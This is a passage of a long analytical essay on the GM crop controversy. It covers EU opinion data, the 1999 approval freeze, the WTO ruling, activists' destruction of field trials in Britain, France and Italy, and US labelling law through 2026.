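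Supermarkets gave in quickly because keeping GM soya was a risk and shoppers gained nothing they could notice from it. Levidow points out that the big chains were also more vulnerable to a scare because they had built up own-brand ranges as a mark of quality. From 1998 EU rules required labels on food with detectable GM soya or maize. A prominent label had not hurt the GM tomato purée of 1996, which had "an easy ride", according to Times Higher Education's *A puree genius at his work*. But by 1999 retailers expected a label to put people off, so they changed their recipes instead of labelling their products.

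These decisions then made the public more suspicious. People in Gaskell's British focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been eating unsafe food for years without anyone telling them. Food companies that sold across Europe changed their ingredients everywhere, even in countries where few people had complained. Farmers could no longer be sure of selling a GM crop, even if the EU had approved it.

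### How far opinion moved

The best figures come from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, which is also the source of the 1996 percentages that Mohorčich reproduces. The researchers classified people by their answers to four questions about GM food. Opponents thought it was risky, not useful and not morally acceptable, and did not want to encourage it. Supporters thought it was useful, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they thought it risky.

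The table shows opponents as a percentage of these two groups combined. For 1996, opposition is 100 minus the support reported by Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006) in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*. The 1999 figures are Gaskell's.

| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | 30 |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | 26 |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | 25 |
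| United Kingdom | 33% | 53% | 20 |
| France | 46% | 65% | 19 |
| Ireland | 27% | 44% | 17 |
| Portugal | 28% | 45% | 17 |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | 12 |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | 8 |
| Finland | 23% | 31% | 8 |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | 7 |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | 3 |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | 1 |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | 1 |

Among people classed as either supporters or opponents, opposition across the EU rose from 39% to 53%. About half the people interviewed were in neither group, because they gave some other mixture of answers or did not answer every question. As a share of everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. A politician who saw only the rise from 39% to 53% could easily have missed that support had fallen much more than opposition had grown, and that many Europeans had ended up without a settled view.

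### National bans and the vote in Brussels

Under the 1990 directive, one country's consent could open the whole European market. The procedure went like this:

1. A company applied to the authorities of one country.
2. If they were in favour, the other governments could object.
3. After an objection, the Commission, the EU's executive, consulted its scientific committees and drafted a decision.
4. A committee of national officials voted on the draft. Approval needed a qualified majority, which at the time was 62 of 87 votes. The largest countries had ten votes each and Luxembourg had two.
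5. If the officials could not reach that majority, the question went to ministers, who needed the same majority. If they failed too, the Commission could adopt its own draft.

The last step in the approval procedure once favoured GM crops, because ministers could change the Commission's draft only if they were unanimous. In the winter of 1996–97 the Commission was therefore able to approve an insect-resistant maize that only one government, France, supported. The maize came from Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss company that became part of Novartis. It carried a marker gene for antibiotic resistance, and some national experts feared that the gene might spread to disease-causing bacteria, but the EU's expert committees found no evidence of risk. The European Parliament denounced the decision in April 1997.

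Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned the maize anyway. The directive allowed a government to provisionally restrict an approved product if it had good reason to think the product dangerous. The EU's scientific committees examined the Austrian and Luxembourg bans and found them unjustified, but ministers would not vote to lift them. A fifth of Austrian voters signed a petition against GM crops in 1997.

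The governments' reasons often had more to do with farming than with food safety. Austria wanted to promote organic agriculture, Denmark worried about weedkillers in its groundwater, and Italy wanted to protect local specialities. EU law recognised only risk as a ground for refusing a crop, so governments often expressed these aims as scientific objections, as Levidow shows. France changed sides in November 1998, when it refused to approve a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape that it had earlier sponsored, because the plant could pass its tolerance to weeds.

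EU environment ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1999. The EU had approved no genetically modified crops since April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). France and Greece called for a formal moratorium, but legal advisers told the ministers that they could not suspend the existing directive, according to a British minister's report to Parliament (Hansard, 1999). Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg therefore declared that they would take steps to suspend new authorisations until the EU adopted full rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The five countries had 30 votes between them, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority.

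Resistance was much broader than the common account of a minority blocking the rest suggests. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces a second declaration, in which Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they intended to authorise no GM product until it was shown to have "no adverse effect on the environment and human health". Read literally, that is the strong version of the precautionary principle. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

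*Moratorium on GMOS* (Down To Earth, 1999) reported that the German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result a "de facto moratorium" but added that legally they could not call it that. According to BioWorld, Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, responded to the French declaration by saying that the Commission had a legal duty to process the dozen or more applications still waiting. Yet her spokesman said there would not be a sufficient majority for new products, The Independent reported. The Commission had the formal power to push approvals through, as it had done with the maize, but chose not to after seeing what had happened that time.

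### Precaution and the new laws

In February 2000 the Commission published a *Communication on the Precautionary Principle*, which set out when the EU could act on suspected risks. It adopted something close to the weak version of the principle, with conditions. The Commission said officials should first assess the risk as fully as the science allows. Any measure should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and stay open to revision as evidence comes in. The Commission warned against aiming for zero risk, but it accepted that where a law requires approval before sale, as the GM directive did, the burden of proof falls on the company.

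The Commission treated precaution as something for politicians to apply once scientists had assessed the risk. Levidow objects that the assessment itself depended on disputed choices. For example, in Swiss laboratory experiments, Bt toxins appeared to harm lacewings, insects that eat the maize pest the toxins are meant to kill. The EU's advisers answered that Bt maize would still do less harm than insecticide. But most European maize farmers did not spray insecticide, so the comparison with unsprayed maize mattered too, and better data on lacewings could not settle which comparison was right.

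Directive 2001/18, which replaced the 1990 law, wrote the precautionary principle into the approval process. It required monitoring and limited approvals to ten years, after which a company had to reapply. Ministers had also agreed in June 1999 that regulators could consider ethics, but they refused to make companies automatically liable for damage, edie reported. In December 2000 the new environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said governments wanted still more laws before they would consider ending the freeze, according to a Reuters report that GMWatch reposted.

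Those laws came in 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 covered the approval and labelling of GM food and animal feed, and gave the scientific assessment to the new European Food Safety Authority. Regulation 1830/2003 required businesses to pass on records of GM ingredients at each stage from farm to shop. Under the two laws, companies had to label food made from GM crops even if no modified DNA remained in it. Refined oil from GM soya therefore needed a label, although a laboratory might not be able to tell it from ordinary oil. Accidental traces below 0.9% were exempt, as were meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed.

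The Commission began approving products again in 2004. Tiberghien and Papic found that it made every decision up to 2006 without a qualified majority of ministers for or against. Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands had started voting in favour, which suggests that labelling really had been their concern. Others kept voting against, so labels and better risk assessments were not the main problem for them. In June 2005 ministers rejected all eight of the Commission's proposals to lift national bans, according to a Commission statement in Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005). It was their first qualified majority against the Commission on GM products.

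### What the trade panel decided

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. WTO rules allow countries to restrict food imports to protect health, but a restriction must normally be based on a risk assessment, and countries must complete their approval procedures without undue delay. The EU denied that a moratorium existed.

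In September 2006 a WTO panel found that a moratorium on approvals had existed from June 1999 to at least August 2003, the month the panel was set up, and that it had caused undue delay. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint (WTO, 2006). It ruled against every national ban before it because none was based on a proper risk assessment. According to InforMEA's summary of the case, the governments could not justify the bans by claiming a lack of scientific evidence, since there was enough to carry out a risk assessment.

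Supporters of GM crops sometimes cite the panel's ruling as a finding that Europe's fears were unscientific. That is a fair criticism of the national bans but not of the whole European system. According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report, the panel said expressly that it had not examined whether GM products were safe, whether they were like conventional ones, or whether the EU had the right to require approval before sale. The panel also rejected several of the complainants' other claims. Campaigners at the Oakland Institute pointed out that governments could still have strict rules, including bans on particular products, if they produced the assessments. The ruling did not oblige anyone to plant a GM crop or buy GM food.

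### The opt-out and what Europe grows

The EU stopped trying to make its governments agree on cultivation. Directive 2015/412 let each of them ban the growing of an EU-approved crop on its territory for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. A government that did not want GM farming no longer had to claim it had found a new danger. Nineteen of the 28 member states opted out for all or part of their territory. The nine that did not included Spain, Portugal, Sweden and Romania, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

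In terms of land planted, the campaigners won almost completely. Guerrero expected Spain to plant nearly 70,000 hectares of GM crops in 2025, about 95% of the EU total, with the rest in Portugal. That puts the EU total at roughly 74,000 hectares. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* reports a world total of 216 million hectares, including 70 million in Brazil, which ranked second behind the United States. The United States therefore grows GM crops on around a thousand times as much land as the EU.

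The comparison slightly exaggerates how much European farmers dislike the crops. They are allowed to plant only one, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, which Guerrero calls obsolete. It is useful mainly where a moth called the corn borer is a serious pest, as in Spain's Ebro valley, where farmers have grown it continuously since 1998.

The campaigners were far less successful with animal feed. Spain imports large amounts of GM soya from the United States, Brazil and Argentina for its livestock, and the European livestock industry as a whole depends on such imports. Europeans therefore eat a good deal of meat from animals raised on crops that their own farmers may not grow. Even the supermarket Iceland made an exception for feed because separating it had become too expensive, as Walker admits in an article reposted by GMWatch. According to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans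 on GM produce in British supermarkets?*, every big British supermarket chain except Waitrose allowed GM feed for pigs and poultry by 2013, and shoppers did not noticeably react. The labelling exemption helps explain this, since most shoppers would not have known about the feed.

### How much the campaigns caused

BSE explains part of the opposition to GM crops, and more of it in Britain than elsewhere. Gaskell and colleagues also report an index of optimism about biotechnology, which compares how many people expected it to improve life with how many expected it to make life worse. In Britain the index slipped from 53 in 1991 to 47 in 1993, then dropped to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999, which fits the timing of the beef crisis. In Germany it fell from 42 to 17 between 1991 and 1993, well before the crisis. Tiberghien and Papic add that organised opposition in Denmark, Austria and Germany also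 came before the crisis, and that Europeans later regained their trust in beef but not in GM food.

Protectionism seems an unlikely motive for European governments, though some American critics suspected it. American maize exports to the EU fell from $400 million in 1996 to $15 million in 1999, but Argentina and Brazil took over much of that trade. European companies such as Novartis were among the leading developers of GM crops, and the largest farmers' organisations mostly supported the technology or stayed neutral.

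EU procedure mattered a great deal, but the same deadlock among governments led to an approval in 1997, a freeze in 1999 and a series of approvals after 2004. The outcome depended on whether the Commission was willing to act alone, which depended on how much trouble it expected. Campaigners caused that trouble, with help from newspapers and from governments, such as Austria's, that already agreed with them.

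The best evidence that campaigning changed minds comes from Greece, where opposition rose by 30 points in three years, more than anywhere else in the EU. Gaskell links the rise to an intensive campaign that reached people before they had firm opinions, as do Tiberghien and Papic. In Austria and Sweden, most people with a settled view already opposed GM food in 1996, so campaigners mainly had to turn existing opinion into policy. British campaigners were lucky that one supermarket owner was already a member of Greenpeace. Without BSE or competition between retailers, campaigners would probably have won less, and more slowly. But neither would have produced a demand for labels or a blockade of soya ships, and the June 1999 declarations seem unlikely to have happened without organised pressure.

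## The destruction of field trials

A developer must test a GM crop outdoors in small authorised plots before selling it in Europe. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) explains that these field trials show whether the added gene is stable, how the plant performs and what risks it poses, and that regulators use the results in their safety assessments. In June 1997 French farmers and environmentalists destroyed a trial of Monsanto's oilseed rape. Over the following decades activists in several countries attacked company, university and government trials.

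Marcel Kuntz, a biologist at the French national research centre CNRS and a fierce critic of the activists, listed such attacks on his website. The list had more than 70 entries from Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, according to *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), a notice from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. Kuntz included only attacks on academic or government research, so the total for all trials must be higher. He could also list only the incidents he heard about. The list leaves out trials that nobody disturbed, so it cannot show how likely an attack was.

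### The Norwich acquittal

On 26 July 1999 Lord Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, led 27 other activists into a field of GM maize at Lyng in Norfolk. The maize tolerated the weedkiller Liberty and belonged to the chemical company AgrEvo, later part of Aventis. The field was part of the government's farm-scale evaluations, which tested how the weedkillers used on such crops affect wildlife. The activists cut down about two of the six acres before they had to stop.

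In April 2000 a jury cleared all 28 of theft but could not agree on criminal damage, according to Farmers Weekly's *Jury undecided in Melchett trial* (2000). Prosecutors tried them again in September. Nobody disputed that they had damaged the maize. They relied on the defence of "lawful excuse" in the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which lets a person damage property to protect other property. Greenpeace (2000) published reports from the court, including the questions that Judge David Mellor gave the jury about each defendant:

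1. Did the defendant take part in damaging the maize?
2. Was the purpose, or might it have been, to protect property that the pollen could directly damage, such as a neighbour's maize?
3. Might the defendant have honestly believed that this property needed immediate protection?
4. Might the defendant have honestly believed that the action was a reasonable way to protect it?

The jury had to acquit if it answered yes to four questions. Wild plants and animals did not count as property, so the environmental campaigners' defence depended on the risk to other people's crops. The jury acquitted all the defendants after five hours.

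The legal test was what the defendants honestly believed, so a juror who thought them quite wrong about pollen could still have acquitted them. *Judge says GM technology not on trial* (Green, 2000) reported that Mellor had told the jury the case was not about whether GM crops were good or bad. Melchett therefore went too far in saying the verdict "totally vindicates" the campaign. The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal* also went too far in suggesting that the verdict cleared the way for more attacks. It did not bind later juries, as a lawyer pointed out in Farmers Weekly's *GM acquittal 'sets no precedent'* (2000). William Brigham, whose family farmed the land, said "the bullies have won" and called the raid frightening.

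In his evidence, which Greenpeace also reported, Melchett said that a new technology should be fully tested before its release. He complained that the maize was planted before the scientists supervising the evaluations first met, and that the trials did not examine human health or the spread of genes. These criticisms were fair, but English Nature and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds supported the evaluations because they thought the results might keep GM crops out of Britain.

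They judged this better than Greenpeace did. The government continued the trials that Greenpeace had tried to stop, and the results gave critics of GM crops some solid evidence. Some of the crops had fewer weeds and fewer of the invertebrates that feed on them. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre was not surprised, since the weedkillers worked well, and said the open question was whether other environmental benefits made up for the loss.

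### Bové and the voluntary reapers

José Bové, an anti-globalisation activist later elected to the European Parliament, was the leading figure in the French attacks. The fullest account, Kuntz's *The GMO case in France*, is hostile to him and describes a campaign of intimidation that weak governments tolerated. In June 1999 activists began attacking public research. They destroyed oilseed rape trials run by INRA, the state agricultural research institute, and rice in a greenhouse at CIRAD, which does agricultural research for developing countries.

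Besides their complaint about pollen, the activists had political objections that a trial could not have answered by finding a crop harmless. In its leaflets, the movement called the fight against GM crops political and accused global capitalism of attacking small farmers. At a public debate in 2002, Bruno Rebelle of Greenpeace said his organisation was not afraid of GM crops. He said they might suit a certain kind of society, but that Greenpeace did not want that society.

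In 2001 a Paris court ordered the agriculture ministry to list the municipalities where trials had taken place the year before, and officials began to publish the sites routinely. Kuntz blames this for much of the later destruction. But people who lived near the trials had an obvious interest in knowing where they were, and Melchett had complained in Norfolk that the government told the public only after planting.

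Bové went to jail in June 2003 for the attack on CIRAD and was released in August after a presidential pardon. Activists destroyed 25 trials that summer by Kuntz's count, or 19 according to Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage* (2003). About 1,500 researchers, including two Nobel prize winners, asked the government to protect the experiments. But 700 other researchers had already signed a petition supporting Bové that described the sabotage as a way of applying the precautionary principle. The petitions show that French scientists disagreed, but not how many were on each side.

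In August 2004 several hundred protesters who called themselves the "voluntary reapers" destroyed two maize trials. The agriculture minister said they had wiped out years of work by hundreds of researchers.

INRA then tried to win over its opponents. At Colmar, in Alsace, it planned a trial of virus-resistant grapevines with a group of local people that included critics of GM crops. Activists destroyed the vines anyway. INRA replanted, and in August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the new vines. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* concluded that some people will always refuse to take part in such dialogue, but also raised the possibility that the violence was partly a demand to be heard.

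In May 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 activists over the vines. Unlike the Norwich jury, the court criticised the field trial itself, finding that the authorities had made a "manifest error" in assessing its risks when they authorised it. The heads of twelve research institutions and universities protested. By then France had no GM field trials left. The last one, of INRA's poplars, had ended in July 2013 because the agriculture minister had not answered a request to extend it.

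### Rothamsted's appeal to the protesters

Scientists at Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute north of London, had seen activists wreck GM trials there in the late 1990s. In 2012 they were growing wheat modified to give off the chemical that aphids release as an alarm signal. One of the scientists recalls in *How to eat an idea* that in the laboratory the smell drove aphids away and attracted the tiny wasps that prey on them. If it also worked outdoors, farmers might need less insecticide.

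Take the Flour Back announced a mass protest for May 2012 and threatened to pull up the wheat. The scientists responded with a YouTube video asking the protesters not to destroy the experiment. It is hard to tell whether the appeal changed anyone's mind, because Rothamsted also obtained a court order and up to 500 police officers turned out on the day. According to Farmers Weekly's *GM wheat field trial fails to deter aphids*, these measures stopped the group from reaching the crop. One man, Hector Christie, got in and pulled up some of the wheat, but the experiment survived.

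The research cost £732,000. The BBSRC, the public body that funds British biology, paid another £1,794,439 for security, and a fence cost £444,000. Rothamsted gave these figures in Farmers Weekly's *9 questions about the GM wheat trial answered*. Protection therefore cost about three times as much as the science. This slightly overstates the cost of guarding the trial against protesters, since the fence also keeps out animals and the security covered other trials too.

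Scientific American reported that the modified wheat had as many aphids as ordinary wheat and yielded no more, though low aphid numbers in those years made the test harder to interpret. The Soil Association's policy director, quoted in the University of Bath's *E-beta-farnesene is best in short bursts* (2015), called the trial a waste of £2.97 million, arguing that aphids are not a serious problem on British wheat. That is a reasonable argument about research priorities, but three quarters of the money went on fencing and security.

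### Rice and vines in Italy

*The history of GM crops in Italy* recounts how Italy in effect banned outdoor trials of GM crops for about two decades before the government allowed tests of gene-edited plants. Gene editing alters a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding foreign genes.

In May 2024 researchers at the University of Milan planted 200 seedlings of a risotto rice edited to resist blast, a fungus that can destroy up to half a crop. Vandals destroyed the trial in June. That autumn the University of Verona planted Chardonnay vines edited to resist downy mildew, and in February 2025 someone destroyed those too. *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research*, a statement by Öko-Progressives Netzwerk, a German group that supports gene editing, blames opponents of the technology but names nobody. Both trials aimed to reduce the need for fungicide, which is higher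 for vines than for most crops. Many environmentalists share that aim.

### How much sabotage reduced the number of trials

Applications to hold field trials in Europe, known as notifications, fell by almost four fifths in five years, from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. These commonly cited figures come from the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008). One notification can cover several sites and years, and some of the trials never took place. The figures also don't distinguish trials that activists destroyed from trials that ran to the end, so they can reflect sabotage only to the extent that fear of it stopped people from applying.

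Lheureux and Menrad attribute the fall mainly to the freeze on new approvals and do not mention sabotage. Companies had little reason to test crops in Europe when they could not sell them there. Mitchell reported in *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003) that two thirds of large companies had cancelled at least one GM research project.

The Commission's breakdown by type of applicant supports this explanation. Research institutes submitted about 16% of notifications between 1991 and 2001, or roughly 25 a year. Around 2002 they submitted about half of a much smaller total, or nearly 30. Companies therefore accounted for almost the whole fall. If fear of sabotage had been the main cause, universities and public institutes should have withdrawn too, since they have less money for guards and fences.

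Sabotage more plausibly contributed to the figures for later years. After the EU began approving products again in 2004, notifications recovered to 111 in 2007, though new member states accounted for about 30 of those. Research institutes' share had fallen to 15%, or about 17 notifications. The Commission suggests that possible reasons include the cost of complying with the rules, a loss of scientific interest, and vandalism, which small organisations find harder to absorb. In an earlier report, covered in Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004), the Commission also said that fear of "malicious destruction" discouraged planting.

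Countries also differed widely. The table combines Lheureux and Menrad's totals with the Commission's.

| Country | Notifications, 1991 to early 2002 | Notifications under the new directive, to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| France | More than 500 | 73 |
| Italy | 272 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 209 | 6 |
| Spain | 180 | 162 |

The freeze applied to the whole EU, so it cannot explain why trials collapsed in Britain and carried on in Spain. Part of the gap is a counting artefact, because Spain requires a new notification every year. Spanish farmers were also already growing GM maize, which gave companies a reason to test more of it. Sabotage may well have contributed in Britain, but the supermarkets had also turned against GM products. Tr numbers fell just as steeply in Italy, where the government did not want trials at all. On this evidence, sabotage was a minor cause of the collapse before 2002, and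 probably a larger cause of the decline in public research afterwards.

### Whether a trial is a test or a release

In April 2002, after activists destroyed a trial of oilseed rape in Belgium, Philippe Busquin, the EU's research commissioner, said that such research was "key to overcoming suspicion and uncertainty" about GM crops (*Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin*, Times Higher Education, 2002). He was making the main objection to the attacks, that some of the campaigners who said nobody knew enough about the crops were destroying experiments that could have supplied the knowledge. The heads of four French research bodies made the same objection in *French research heads condemn destruction of GM crop trials* (Times Higher Education, 2004), and added that only outdoor trials can confirm what scientists find in greenhouses.

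Doug Parr of Greenpeace gave edie the activists' answer: "it's impossible to assess the risk without encountering the risk." On this view, an outdoor trial is already a small, irreversible release because pollen travels. Greenpeace cited contaminated cotton in Greece and oilseed rape in Britain and France. The contamination was real, and in 2000 the French government ordered the destruction of 600 hectares of oilseed rape. But that crop had grown from seed accidentally mixed with GM seed, not from field trials.

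Parr's argument resembles the one behind the scientists' moratorium of 1974, but those scientists were suspending their own work and soon agreed on conditions for resuming it. Greenpeace wanted full testing before any release but counted outdoor tests as releases. No crop could meet that standard, because some questions can only be answered in a field. For example, Rothamsted's wheat repelled aphids indoors but had no effect on them outdoors.

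The argument also doesn't justify every attack. CIRAD's rice was in a greenhouse. At Forchheim in Germany, activists damaged a government-funded maize trial in two successive years, according to GMWatch's *More attacks on coexistence trial field*. The researchers there were studying how farmers could grow GM and conventional maize near each other, which people worried about stray pollen would need to know.

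The scientists' objection also has limits. ISAAA described most of the experiments on Kuntz's list as safety tests, but many trials mainly test whether a modified plant works as intended. Discover's *Seeds of Conflict* describes wrecked German potato trials that were publicly funded proofs of concept, years away from any product. Destroying them wasted researchers' work and public money, but it probably deprived the public of little safety evidence.

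## Why the campaign won in Europe and lost in the United States

Opposition to GM crops began in the United States, not Europe. In *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, Schurman and Munro (2006) trace it to the mid-1970s, when the Washington activists Jeremy Rifkin and Ted Howard published a widely read attack on genetic engineering. For the next twenty years, American campaigners had few followers, little money and no powerful allies. Schurman and Munro argue that the ideas these campaigners developed in that time made the 1990s movement possible.

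American farmers nevertheless adopted the crops quickly. Herbicide-tolerant soya rose from 17% of US soya area in 1997 to 68% in 2001, according to USDA ERS's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. The table shows the GM share of three crops around 2000 (from *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology) and in June 2026 (from USDA NASS's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%*, 2026).

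| Crop | Around 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soya | Over half | 95% |
| Maize | 25% | 92% |
| Upland cotton | Over 70% | 94% |

All three shares were slightly lower in 2026 than in 2025, but there is little room left for them to grow.

### Rifkin's lawsuit and the StarLink recall

Rifkin's best-known court victory delayed an experiment with genetically modified bacteria. Steven Lindow, a plant scientist at the University of California, wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria from which he had removed a gene that helps frost form. The National Institutes of Health approved the test in 1983. Rifkin's foundation sued, arguing that the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the experiment. An appeals court agreed the next year. But the law only required officials to study the effects before deciding. They did so, and the test went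 ahead in 1987.

The campaigns came much closer to a national scandal in September 2000, when a coalition of campaign groups had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a Bt maize owned by the European company Aventis. American regulators had licensed StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use, because its insect-killing protein broke down slowly in digestion tests and they could not rule out allergies. Schurman and Munro describe recalls worth millions of dollars, payments to buy back crops and enormous losses for exporters. Government scientists tested blood from people who reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused them.

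StarLink exposed a serious failure to keep feed maize out of human food. Farmers still planted more Bt maize, whose share of the American maize area rose from 19% in 2000 to 87% in 2025, according to USDA ERS. But the industry became more cautious. Schurman and Munro say some of the largest biotechnology companies narrowed their work to a few crops, largely because of the activists.

### From Proposition 37 to a federal label

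Campaigners then concentrated on labelling. Center for Food Safety, one of the main campaign groups, reports in *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) that labelling bills or ballot initiatives appeared in more than 30 states between 2012 and 2015. The most important was California's Proposition 37, voted on in November 2012. It led comfortably in early polls but lost by about 51% to 49% after seed and food companies spent roughly $46 million against it, about five times what its supporters spent.

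The Center for Food Safety says polls consistently find that over 90% of Americans favour disclosure. The Californian result suggests that much of this support is shallow, since nearly half of it disappeared once voters heard about costs and exemptions. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that ordinary Americans have no opinion on GM food, which they eat in huge quantities, and that surveys of their fears are therefore not valid. That claim is too strong, because millions of people voted for Proposition 37, but it is a good reason not to treat a poll answer as a political demand.

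Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014. Connecticut and Maine had also passed laws, but theirs would apply only if enough neighbouring states followed. Vermont's had no such condition and took effect in July 2016, so national food companies faced the prospect of different labels in different states. Congress passed a federal law within the month, partly to prevent this (Science 2.0, *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Law List Is Announced*, 2018). The federal law cancelled Vermont's but required a national label.

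Vermont's labelling law gave researchers a rare chance to measure the effects of compulsory labels. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk surveyed people before and after the labels appeared, and found that opposition to GM food fell by about 19% in Vermont compared with the rest of the country. Aaron Adalja of Cornell University and colleagues studied supermarket sales and found that the labels had no effect on demand, but that the public debate about labelling led more people to buy products already marked as non-GMO. These findings count against the prediction, shared by Greenpeace and the food industry, that labels would drive shoppers away, though they come from one small state and from labels in small print. European supermarkets never tested how shoppers would respond to labels, because they removed GM ingredients from their recipes first.

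The federal label has been compulsory since January 2022. It uses the word "bioengineered", and companies can provide the information through text, a symbol, a QR code or a text-message service, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025). The Department of Agriculture exempted highly refined foods in which tests could not detect modified genetic material. The Center for Food Safety, which sued over the rules in 2020, estimates that this exemption left out about 70% of GM ingredients, mostly in products such as fizzy drinks and cooking oil.

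In October 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the exemption because failing to detect modified material in a food does not show that the food contains none (University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture, *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*). On 3 August 2026 a lower court set 1 January 2028 as the end date for the exemption and for the options of using only a QR code or a text message. The department had asked for 2029 (Haynes Boone, *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes*, 2026). By late August the department had not yet sent a replacement rule for White House review. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, reported that many more processed foods may need labels as a result. That would bring the United States close to the rule on refined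 oil that the EU adopted in 2003, through a lawsuit and long after the press had lost interest.

### Whether Europeans trusted their regulators less

Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues asked in *Worlds apart?* (1999) why Americans seemed untroubled by a technology that caused Europeans so much difficulty. The usual answer is that BSE had destroyed Europeans' trust in food regulators, while Americans still trusted theirs. Some indexes list the article as retracted, so it is safer to judge that answer on other evidence.

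Some of the evidence supports this explanation. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* describes an earlier scandal in which hospitals gave patients blood contaminated with HIV, and courts in Western Europe later convicted several officials. In a British and American study of GM biscuits, reported in ConfectioneryNews' *Europe concerned about GM biscuits* (2003), European shoppers were less likely than Americans to believe information from government and food safety authorities. But the United States had contaminated blood too, and *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* finds that people on both sides of the Atlantic rank their sources similarly, with doctors and scientists at the top, campaign groups in the middle and industry near the bottom. Europeans may still have trusted all of these sources less, since a ranking does not show how much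 people trust each one.

Medicines are a harder test. If distrust were the whole story, Europeans should have rejected GM medicines as well, since those also come from large companies under government supervision. They did not. GM bacteria and yeast make most of the world's insulin, as Mohorčich notes, with no comparable protest. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, offer a better explanation. They divided people in a survey of 17 European countries by whether they saw risks and benefits in GM food:

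- 62% saw risks and no benefits, and 83% of these opposed it.
- 18% saw both, and 52% of these thought it should be encouraged.
- 14% saw benefits and no risks, and 81% of these thought it should be encouraged.
- 6% saw neither.

About half of those who saw both were therefore willing to accept the risk. In discussion groups, people were generally positive about medical uses but asked why anyone should modify food when the shops were already full of it. This explains why people accepted genetically engineered insulin, but not why Europe and America differed over food, since American shoppers got no more out of herbicide-tolerant soya than Europeans did.

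The trust explanation also implies that European policy should have relaxed as trust returned. Trust in national governments and in the biotechnology industry rose considerably between 2005 and 2010. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that the share of Europeans reluctant about GM food fell from 86% in 1999 to 60% in 2019. This measure is broader than the Eurobarometer groupings used for 1996 and 1999. Yet in 2015 most EU governments chose to ban cultivation.

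### How different the two publics were

American policy was friendlier to GM food than American opinion was. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* cites a comparison in which 53% to 77% of American consumers accepted moving genes from one plant to another, depending on the type of transfer, against 18% to 38% of French consumers. But consumers in both countries mostly rejected other kinds of transfer, which would include putting a bacterial gene into maize, and Americans were already eating maize of that kind.

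Poll results depended heavily on how the question was worded. In American polls that Mohorčich collected, 51% of people in 1999 said they would be more likely to buy food modified to resist insects, and only 27% said less likely. *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* (2000) said that most consumers were probably unaware how many biotechnology products were already in use. American and European opinion did differ, but not nearly enough to explain a thousandfold difference in the area planted. *Seeds, food and trade wars* similarly calls the link between public opinion and the transatlantic trade dispute tenuous, and points to interest groups on both sides.

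Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, attributes the difference to political culture. Her book *Designs on Nature* compares the United States, Britain and Germany, and argues that each country has its own settled ways of deciding which expert claims to believe. Americans expect opposing sides to argue against each other, often in court, while Germans expect representatives of different interests to negotiate an agreement. This theory predicts the form of the disputes well, since American campaigners sued in 1983 and were still suing in 2026. It also predicts differences within Europe, which most of the other explanations treat as a single place. It explains the timing much less well, because British political culture can hardly have changed between 1996, when shoppers were happily buying GM tomato paste, and 1999.

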